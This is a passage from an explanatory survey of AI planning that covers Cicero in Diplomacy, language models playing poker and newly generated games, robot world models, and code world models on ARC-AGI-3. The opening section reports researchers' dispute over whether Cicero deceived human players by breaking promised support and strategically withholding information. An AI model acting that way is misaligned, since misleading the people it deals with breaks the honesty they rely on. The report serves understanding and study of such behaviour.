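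Cicero's league result is better evidence of its ability to predict and plan than of its ability to negotiate. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero was just as successful after the researchers removed some of its ability to communicate. In the paper's two dozen games between Cicero and people, which took more than 200 player-hours, Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty with persuasion and deception. May, one of the researchers, attributed Cicero's success to its choice of moves in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) and said it doesn't react much to what other players write.

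### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* explains that they did so because strong players lie less than beginners, as dependable alliances make more complex long-term strategies possible. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, Mike Lewis of the Cicero team implied in a tweet that the program could not deliberately deceive anyone.

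Park, who examined the game data Meta released with its paper, disagreed. Park told Courthouse News that the data contained "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players" and that the program had become "a master of deception".

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Cicero's messages normally reflect its plan at the time of writing, but it replans whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest plan. It can therefore promise support, find a better move and attack the recipient without warning. Another part of the program blocks messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a warning to a player it plans to attack. Noam Brown, one of the developers, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans at a classic board game* that the bot sometimes leaves out information strategically.

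Cicero also made false statements about its plans by mistake. Its developers added a filter for messages that contradicted those plans, but in a test on 1,013 messages the filter caught only 65 per cent of the contradictions.

"Largely honest" may fairly describe most of Cicero's messages when it sent them, but it suggests that an ally could rely on Cicero more than was the case. The later games are hard to reconcile with the phrase "master of deception", since USC Viterbi reports that people in those games lied intentionally more often than Cicero and persuaded others more successfully.

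### Language models at the poker table

Cicero's designers built it for one game. More recent studies test whether general-purpose language models can play strategic games from a description of the rules. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model played 100 hands against each of several conventional programs in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, and in limit Texas hold'em.

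All eight language models lost to the programs based on counterfactual regret minimisation. In Leduc hold'em, the losses ranged from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for the smallest model. Some of the larger models beat programs not designed to find an equilibrium. Each match had only 100 hands, so small differences in chips are weak evidence of differences in skill.

The models' written reasoning showed three kinds of error: they relied on rules of thumb, misjudged the strength of their hands, and sometimes acted against their own conclusions. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten weak and favoured folding, although the hand had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. The small model Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

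The researchers then tried two ways of improving Qwen2.5-7B. In one, they trained it on expert-style reasoning and rewarded it for actions that a solver favoured. In the other, called ToolPoker, they trained it to call the solver during play:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −68.5 chips | −101.0 |
| Trained to play without a solver | −34.0 | −70.2 |
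| Trained to call a solver (ToolPoker) | −3.0 | −5.0 |

ToolPoker almost broke even because the solver chose its actions. This makes it a practical way to build a poker agent, but its result is weak evidence about the language model's own strategic ability. The method also requires a solver for the game, and none would be available for a new negotiation.

### Knowing what the opponent will do

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) investigates the source of such errors inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who picked each letter with a fixed probability. The model saw the payoffs and all previous choices, but not the probability.

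Linear probes estimated the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activations more accurately than the model did when asked directly. But the model made poor use of this information. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's play. For Llama, that response would have captured 96 per cent of the possible improvement.

When the researchers added the probe's estimate to the prompt, the models changed their actions considerably but did not consistently earn more, so a correct belief about the opponent was not enough to reliably improve their results. However, the prompt for these games asked for a single letter and no explanation, so the finding may not apply to models that reason at length before they act.

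Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found a similar mismatch without looking inside the models. They tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, asking each model for its belief about the opponent's hidden state and, in a separate request, for its action. The models gave 39 to 53 per cent of their probability to actions that were best under their stated beliefs, compared with 36 to 38 per cent by chance. Because the requests were separate, the action may have followed a belief that the model did not state.

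### Stronger models on newly generated games

Much stronger models have since done far better on games they could not have memorised. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program that generates two-player betting games with unfamiliar rules. One game has eight cards and three private cards per player. Between betting rounds, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent risk of paying a chip. A later round can let players press, hold or bluff simultaneously. Each king in a hand lowers its final score.

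Twelve models played about 40,000 matches on 50 of these games. The researchers tested nine of them in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September. Each match was a single deal, and no memory carried over from earlier matches. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated strength, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B ranked last, well behind the others.

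Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. Against an opponent that played the equilibrium, five frontier models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Against the same opponent, 99.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative. These models could not call a solver, so the poor results of GPT-4o and o4-mini no longer describe what language models can do.

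A player can break even against an equilibrium opponent without playing an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even against an opponent who randomises correctly. The models generally did not randomise as an equilibrium strategy would, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. The researchers estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the best models. That estimate assumes the model plays an equilibrium strategy at all its other decisions, so an opponent who exploited the whole strategy might gain more.

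Another experiment replaced the opponent with a fixed program. On five games, the researchers scored the models from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. When the prompt included the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. These models could play almost perfectly when given an accurate description of an opponent, whereas the older open models in the study by Sobotka and colleagues could not reliably play that well based on their beliefs about an opponent. The newer models still had difficulty working out the strategy from a few moves.

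The researchers also generated a market game and a contract negotiation, where both sides can gain from an agreement. Models that did well at betting tended to do well at these too. The study ranks the models against one another but not against human negotiators. The researchers left games with more than two players to future work, so the results don't show how the same models would handle alliances in Diplomacy.

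### Equilibrium, prediction or habit

Researchers who see equilibrium reasoning as essential can point to poker, where programs designed to play an equilibrium strategy beat every language model that Lin and colleagues tested. Others think that, outside zero-sum games, an agent mainly needs to predict what people will do and know their customs. A tournament in no-press Diplomacy offers the most direct comparison of these views. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered four programs in 200 games with 62 people. Each program played 50 games, each time with six people and no other program. The researchers also tested the programs against a mixture of other programs.

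| Program | How it chooses actions | Score with other programs | Score with people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Planning with a penalty for unusual play | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty in training | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Equilibrium learned without human data | 13% | 13% | 32 |

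DORA's result shows that computing an equilibrium is not enough when the other players follow different conventions. Best-responding to predicted human habits was not the best method either, because the imitation model makes more blunders than people do and BRBot learned to rely on those blunders. The Diplodocus programs model other players as avoiding very bad moves, so their predictions are more reliable. Their lead over BRBot was within the margin of error in the human tournament but clear in the games with other programs.

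An older program that only imitated human moves scored 6 per cent in those games. The comparison is not exact because that program used a different network, but it suggests that imitating human social habits without planning is not enough to play well.

The successful programs searched only part of the game. Diplodocus, for example, looks one turn ahead, considers at most 30 likely actions per player, and uses a learned value function for everything after that. It calculates an equilibrium mainly to predict how people pursuing their own interests will depart from their usual play. A language model might learn to make such predictions without running an explicit algorithm, and the GENSTRAT results make this plausible for two-player betting games.

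Equilibrium analysis can also help people design the rules. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models contribute to a shared project one after another. The system's designers proved that suitable rewards make contributing the best choice for every agent, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium. The agents then have less need to work out for themselves whether cooperating will benefit them.

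An agent that relies on human habits is vulnerable if people treat it differently from how they treat each other. Cicero learned its predictions from games between people, but in the later matches USC Viterbi found that players lied to it more once they recognised it as an AI. Cicero would need new data about how people behave towards machines, whereas an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker keeps its guarantee however the opponent behaves.

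## Robots that plan by optimising actions in a learned model

A chess program can list every legal move, but a planner can't list every movement of a robot arm, because the movements vary continuously. A typical command to an arm has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. Even if each number had only ten possible values, there would be ten million possible actions at every step, far too many for a search tree. Robot planners therefore use *trajectory optimisation*, which means optimising the whole sequence of actions at once, as in the earlier example of a truck reversing into a loading bay.

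### Optimise, act and look again

Given a world model $f$ and a cost $c$, which is low when things go well, the planner looks for the actions $a_1$ to $a_H$ with the lowest total predicted cost over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_t = f(\hat s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $\hat s_0$ is the present state and the other states are predictions. The cost could be the gripper's distance from a target plus a small penalty for large movements. Many planners count only the cost of the final state.

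A plan made in advance fails if the gripper slips or the model is slightly wrong. *Model predictive control* reduces this problem by replanning after each action. The robot optimises a sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes the new state and optimises a new sequence from there. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) contrasts this with dynamic programming, which uses a value function to find a policy for every state. Model predictive control optimises actions only for the robot's current state, but must do so at every step.

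Gradient descent can optimise the sequence by calculating how a small change in each action would affect the cost, then adjusting the actions to reduce it. A popular alternative is the *cross-entropy method*, which needs only the predicted costs. It draws random candidate sequences, keeps the best and draws the next candidates from a distribution fitted to those.

Suppose a gripper on a rail has to travel 10 cm in two moves, and the cost is its distance from the target at the end. The planner starts with a normal distribution for each move, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 cm, and draws six candidates:

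| First move (cm) | Second move (cm) | Predicted end | Cost | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| −2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | no |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 8 | no |
| −4 | 1 | −3 | 13 | no |

In the three best candidates, the first move averages 5 cm and the second 3 cm, both with a standard deviation of about 0.8 cm. The planner draws six new candidates from distributions with these means and standard deviations. The average plan now ends at 8 cm instead of 0, and candidates with moves close to 6 cm and 4 cm, which would reach the target, are far more common. After several rounds, the planner returns the average plan. If the robot then tries to move 6 cm but covers only 5.5 cm, the next optimisation starts from 5.5 cm.

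### V-JEPA 2-AC

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC applies this method to a real robot arm, using a world model learned from video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages of training. In the first, an encoder network learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with parts of each clip hidden. It had to predict a learned *representation* of the hidden parts, a grid of numbers that summarises what they show, instead of their pixels. This let it ignore unpredictable details, as Yann LeCun, a member of the team, had proposed in 2022.

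In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters. Given the current representation, the arm's position and an action, it predicts the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. Training used less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including failures, and no rewards or task labels.

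A person sets a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a representation $z_g$. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions that minimise the sum of the absolute differences between $z_g$ and the predicted final representation. The same model can therefore pursue any goal that somebody can photograph, without further training.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, which they had adapted to the same kind of arm. The table shows average success rates, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

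| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. The two tasks used different goal images and few trials, so the success rates are only rough estimates.

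Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics card, with 800 candidates evaluated in each of ten rounds. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so each candidate took about 150 times as long to evaluate. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task.

However, the planner looked only one action ahead in these timed tests. For pick-and-place tasks, it also needed two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. A person had therefore divided the task into stages beforehand. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

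### Larger models and longer predictions

Looking further ahead is difficult because the model makes each prediction from its previous one, so errors accumulate. Suppose each step magnifies the existing error by 20 per cent and adds another 1 mm. The total error is about 7 mm after five steps, 26 mm after ten and 187 mm after twenty. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon.

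A planner that looks only a short way ahead cannot solve some tasks even with a perfect model. To place a cup on a shelf, the arm first has to reach down for it, and the camera image may then look less like the goal than it did at the start. A short-sighted planner will avoid reaching down because doing so increases the difference between the image and the goal.

One response is to train a larger model to make longer predictions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training computation grew, and a curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the errors of the two largest. In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in this order: moving the arm, moving it while holding an object, getting around an obstacle, and pushing an object towards a target.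 The last required about 100 times as much training computation as the first.

On the obstacle task, models trained to predict two steps from their own output showed no clear improvement with size, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. When Zholus and colleagues extended this part of the training to ten steps, larger models did reliably better, but small ones still tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

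Given a single photograph of the goal, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects with a real arm in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent and completed pick-and-place tasks in 27 per cent. Planning took several seconds even on multiple graphics processors.

### Planning at two or more speeds

*Hierarchical planning* covers the same stretch of time in fewer, longer steps. If a coarse model replaced twenty steps with five and still erred by 1 mm per step, the error in the example would fall from 187 mm to 7 mm. Longer steps are harder to predict, so the real gain is smaller.

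*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a two-level planner based on V-JEPA 2-AC. The upper level's world model predicts how the scene will look after a longer stretch of movement. A *macro-action* summarises that stretch in four numbers, which another network has learned to extract from recorded movements. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal image. Its first predicted scene becomes the goal for the lower level, which finds the actual arm movements. Both levels use the cross-entropy method and plan again after every step.

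The upper level supplies the intermediate goals that people had to photograph for the original system. Given only a photograph of the final goal, the original planner never completed a pick-and-place task, while the two-level planner placed a cup in 70 per cent of 50 trials and a box in 60 per cent. The two-level planner's failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, which suggests that its coarse goals are sometimes not detailed enough for precise control.

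LeCun's new company, AMI, has since worked with New York University on a version in which each level also learns its own representation. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The lower levels represent the positions of the legs, which change quickly and are hard to predict far ahead. The upper levels lose most of this detail but keep the robot's location, which matters for finding a route. Using three levels instead of one raised the success rate from 18 to 73 per cent and required less computation.

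Adding levels can make the planner worse. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63 per cent, and a three-level planner did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. Zhang and colleagues have applied the method to recordings of real robots, but have not yet used it to control one.

### When the optimiser exploits the model

Even over a short horizon, a plan can score well either because it works or because the model's prediction is too favourable, and the optimiser treats both the same way. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates. If the model badly misjudges one random plan in a thousand, a search of ten plans will rarely include one, but a search of 9,000 will include about nine.

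Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* One test used DINO-WM, a world model that also predicts representations of images, to plan a route through a doorway between two simulated rooms. They ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds with 300 candidates each, and tried out the current plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the plan's predicted result kept improving. In one case, the plan after ten rounds reached the goal, but the plan after 30 ended on the wrong side of the wall despite having a better predicted result.

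Part of the problem on this task arose because some recorded positions did not match the pictures. But the effect also appeared with other models and tasks. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8 per cent or less.

One remedy is to forbid actions outside the range seen in training. This raised success in the doorway task from 39 to 52 per cent but lowered it in two other tasks, where it also ruled out useful actions or failed to stop bad combinations of ordinary ones. Another remedy is to train several models and treat a plan as unreliable when their predictions differ, but the planner then has to run every model on every candidate plan.

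Tian and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. A small network takes consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the next. If its estimate differs from the actions in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. For example, a plan might contain small movements while the model predicts a jump to the other side of the wall. The models in these tests predict one state for every five actions. Many different sets of five actions lead to the same place, so the network estimates only their sum. The check raised success in the doorway task to 76 per cent and added at most about 3 per cent to planning time across the tests. The network takes minutes to train.

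Frequent replanning also helps, since each new observation corrects the model's estimate of the state of the world. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that, with a small search in another maze task, the planner's final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3 per cent of episodes, but the best-scoring one succeeded in only 56.2 per cent. Replanning still led to success there, but it cannot undo a dropped glass, and every round of planning takes time. According to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), researchers at New York University, including LeCun, are working on a world model that responds during planning when its predictions do not match what happens, for instance when an object is lighter than expected.

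Some failures come from the planner rather than the learned model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept three world models unchanged and altered only how the cross-entropy method draws its candidates. Two of these models read actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner draws each of the five at random, so they partly cancel out and the robot mostly jitters. Drawing one action and holding it for the whole block cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. By this measure, a better planner could have avoided at least 55 per cent of the original failures, or at least 38 per cent after allowing for chance. These avoidable failures include those caused by plans that exploit errors in the model, because a different search may never find such plans.

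A model's average prediction error only partly indicates how well a robot will plan with it. Zholus and colleagues found a strong correlation between prediction error and planning performance across their models, but *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate predictions of recorded events, whereas a planner has to rank actions that were not taken in the recordings.

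### Training a policy in imagination

The Dreamer agents use a learned world model to train a policy and then act without search, whereas MuZero still searches its model when it plays. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe the latest version of Dreamer, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They tested it on finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, making a series of better tools and digging deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

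Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learns a function that predicts rewards and a policy that imitates human players. In the last stage, the policy chooses actions and the world model predicts what follows, starting from recorded scenes. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to better results than expected. A value function estimates the rewards that would come after the imagined scene ends.

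This policy could also exploit errors in the world model, because it learns from imagined results. Training therefore penalises it for departing too far from the imitated human play.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4 and the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Dreamer 3 learned by playing the game, whereas Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 one-hour games and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An imitation policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Imagination training helped most with the hardest items.

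The agent is the first to obtain a diamond without playing the game during training, but it did so in only about seven games, or 0.7 per cent. The researchers also supplied the long-range plan by giving the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play.

Dreamer 4 does its heavy computation in advance and can act at the speed of the game, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC plans for 16 seconds before each movement. But Dreamer 4's policy learned 20 specific tasks and would need more training for a new one, while V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a new photograph.

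### Planners and direct policies

Many robots use no explicit world model. A *vision-language-action model*, such as RT-2, OpenVLA or π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into the robot's movements. It usually learns by imitating demonstrations. Zhu points out three weaknesses of this approach: it needs demonstrations of a wide range of situations, small mistakes can lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, and imitation alone offers no way to do better than the demonstrators.

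The tests of the two-level planner included several direct policies:

| System | Goal given as | Place cup | Place box | Open or close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST | text | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| π0.5 | text | 68% | 36% | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with two levels | image | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The two-level planner matched π0.5 on the cup and beat it on the box, with far less training data. However, a photograph of the finished task contains more information than an instruction such as "put the box on the plate", including exactly where the box should go. An instruction is also usually much easier to give in a home.

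The results for RoboJEPA are more mixed. In the same tests, π0.5 grasped objects in only 5 per cent of trials and never lifted one, far below RoboJEPA's largest model. But it completed 53 per cent of the pick-and-place tasks, about twice as many as that model. Zholus and colleagues suggest that π0.5 did badly at lifting because its robot data contained many pick-and-place tasks but few instructions with words like "lift". If so, direct policies do better than planners on tasks that people have demonstrated often, but worse on less familiar ones.

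A robot can also combine a learned policy with planning in a learned model. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to propose actions and predict their consequences. The system can carry out a proposal immediately, or generate many, improve them by gradient descent and choose the best. This resembles AlphaZero's use of a policy to direct its search. Across ten simulated tasks, the planner succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for a similar world model that planned with the cross-entropy method. In a comparison on four tasks, it also planned 32 times as fast, because it did not start from random movements. When the goal was 100 steps away instead of the usual 25, its average success rate on four tasks was only 46.2 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for the older planner.

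## Agents that write a simulator and plan inside it

The world models that robots plan with are trained networks, and nobody can find their mistakes by reading the weights. For a game, or anything else with exact rules, a language model can instead write the world model as an ordinary program, which people can read and other programs can test. If the program is correct, its predictions stay correct however far ahead a planner looks.

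### From a rulebook to a program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) built an agent of this kind for two-player games. A language model is given a written description of the rules and records of a few games played with random moves. It then writes a *code world model*, a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, update the state after a move, return what each player can see, and detect when the game has ended and with what result.

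The first version of the program often contains mistakes. The researchers therefore turn every move in the sample games into tests, such as whether the program predicts the right next position. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and rewrites the program. It can revise a single program in one long conversation, or keep several candidate programs and mostly revise those that pass many tests or have had few revisions so far.

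The agent then plans inside the finished program using Monte Carlo tree search. The language model also writes functions that estimate the value of a position. The sample games don't contain correct values to check these functions against, so the researchers choose the best one by tournament. If every part is correct, the agent's play approaches optimal play as search time increases.

Card games need one more function, because the search has to start from a full state and the player sees only part of it. The language model writes a function that takes what one player has seen and done and returns a complete history consistent with it, including the deal. A test runs this history through the program and checks that it produces the same observations. For example, if a player holds a king and faces a bet, the history must deal that player the king and have the opponent bet. The test works even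 if the sample games never reveal the hidden cards. Passing it shows that a history is possible, but not that it is likely. A poker player would suspect that an opponent who bets has good cards, but the test doesn't require the function to reflect that.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten games, five of them with hidden information. They had invented four of the ten, so those could not have been in the language model's training data. The agent played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, and did as well or better in nine of the ten games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports a later replication on Connect Four, with a score of 29 to 1 against the same language model playing without a simulator. The model calls for all of Aguilar Martín's experiments cost about $2.

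The lead of simulator-based planning over direct play may have shrunk since then. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, made nearly faultless decisions in newly generated betting games without a simulator.

### An accurate simulator that still loses

Randomly played games are a poor test of a simulator because a planner does not play at random. Aguilar Martín showed this with a board game that breaks ties by comparing the two sides' material when the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players.

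A program without this rule can pass every test if the rule does not decide any of the sample games. The program is right about more than 98 per cent of the states that the planner visits, but the few it gets wrong are the ones that decide the game, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the agent will play. A planner using this program has no reason to collect material before the limit. In 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, an agent with this gap scored 40.4 per cent, counting each draw as half a win. An agent with a correct simulator scored 49.5 per cent.

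The expected damage is the cost of missing the rule multiplied by the chance that the tests miss it. If a rule comes up in a share $r$ of random games and the test uses $N$ games,

$$\text{danger} = \text{cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

For the tie-break rule, the loss is 0.091, the difference between the two win rates. A sample of 20 random games would miss the rule 60 per cent of the time, and a sample of 200 less than 1 per cent of the time. For a rule that comes up in one random game in 10,000, however, even 2,000 games would miss it 82 per cent of the time.

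In Aguilar Martín's experiments, a few well-chosen examples did not repair the program. The GPT-5.4 models correctly wrote down the rules they were given but never worked out the missing rule, even from examples that showed it in action. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules rather than inferring them.

The functions that guess hidden information can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon by hand, along with a faulty guessing function that made no errors in 8,156 checks on random games but lost every game it was used in. Replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. This remedy requires a planner that already knows the true rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have. The agent can instead keep testing its program against its own experience as it plays, since its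 plans take it to the states that matter.

### Games without stated rules

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of such unfamiliar worlds. Each world is a turn-based game with several levels. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 possible colours and a list of legal actions. It isn't told what the shapes represent, what the actions do or how to win.

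ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test. An agent has to explore, because it only gets information by acting. It has to model the game by turning its observations into rules that predict what it has not yet seen. It has to set itself a goal, with very few rewards to guide it. And it has to plan a way to that goal and correct the plan when something unexpected happens. ARC Prize does not grade these abilities separately.

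The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it takes on each completed level compared with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the 25 public ones.

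Experiments also count as actions, so an agent that presses every button to see what happens gets a worse score. Thinking and running programs do not count, which makes planning in a simulator appealing.

At launch, the best verified score was 0.51 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent on the semi-private games used for official tests. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models to see what went wrong. Sometimes a model noticed what an action did in one place but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for one it knew. In other cases, it completed a level without learning anything it could use on the next.

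### Forgetting between moves

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. The scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers looked at the *harness*, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize uses a plain harness without tools so that it can compare all models under the same conditions.

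The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol lost much of its world model along with its plan, whereas a robot that replans after every movement discards only the plan.

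OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from earlier turns and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to start from the beginning.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it avoids settings specific to one company to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

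GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. With the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum reduced the total cost from $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

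Other recent models show a similar gap. The following figures come from ARC Prize's reports, from ARC Prize's *Results* page and from an account of the December 2026 results by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

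With the adapter, these models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness. Unlike the adapter, the standard harness may therefore measure how well a model decides what to write down for its own later use.

### Writing the rules down and testing them

Before these models existed, several teams tried to improve results by telling agents how to approach the task. Zeng and colleagues, for example, built a harness called Schema, in which a language model first decides which patches of colour in the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that states how each action changes them, tests the program against everything it has observed, and plans by simulating actions in it.

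Suppose a blue square moves one place to the right whenever the agent takes action 1, and stops at grey squares. The agent writes this as a rule in a program and replays its earlier moves through it. The program predicts the blue square's position correctly every time, but fails to predict that a green bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter by one square per move. Because of this mismatch, the agent examines the bar, which may show how many moves are left. It adds the bar to the program and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the exit before the bar runs out, all without taking an action in the real game.

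Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures slightly overstate its performance because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The reruns used Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8, or GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher reasoning effort.

Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET had built a similar agent that also had to simplify its program regularly. It worked, but nobody could tell which parts were responsible. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) set out to separate their effects.

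### Does the agent need a simulator?

Rodionov compared four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each version added one requirement to the one before:

1. The *text* version has to keep a written description of how it thinks the game works.
2. The *simulator* version also has to maintain a program that simulates the game, and a planner that uses it.
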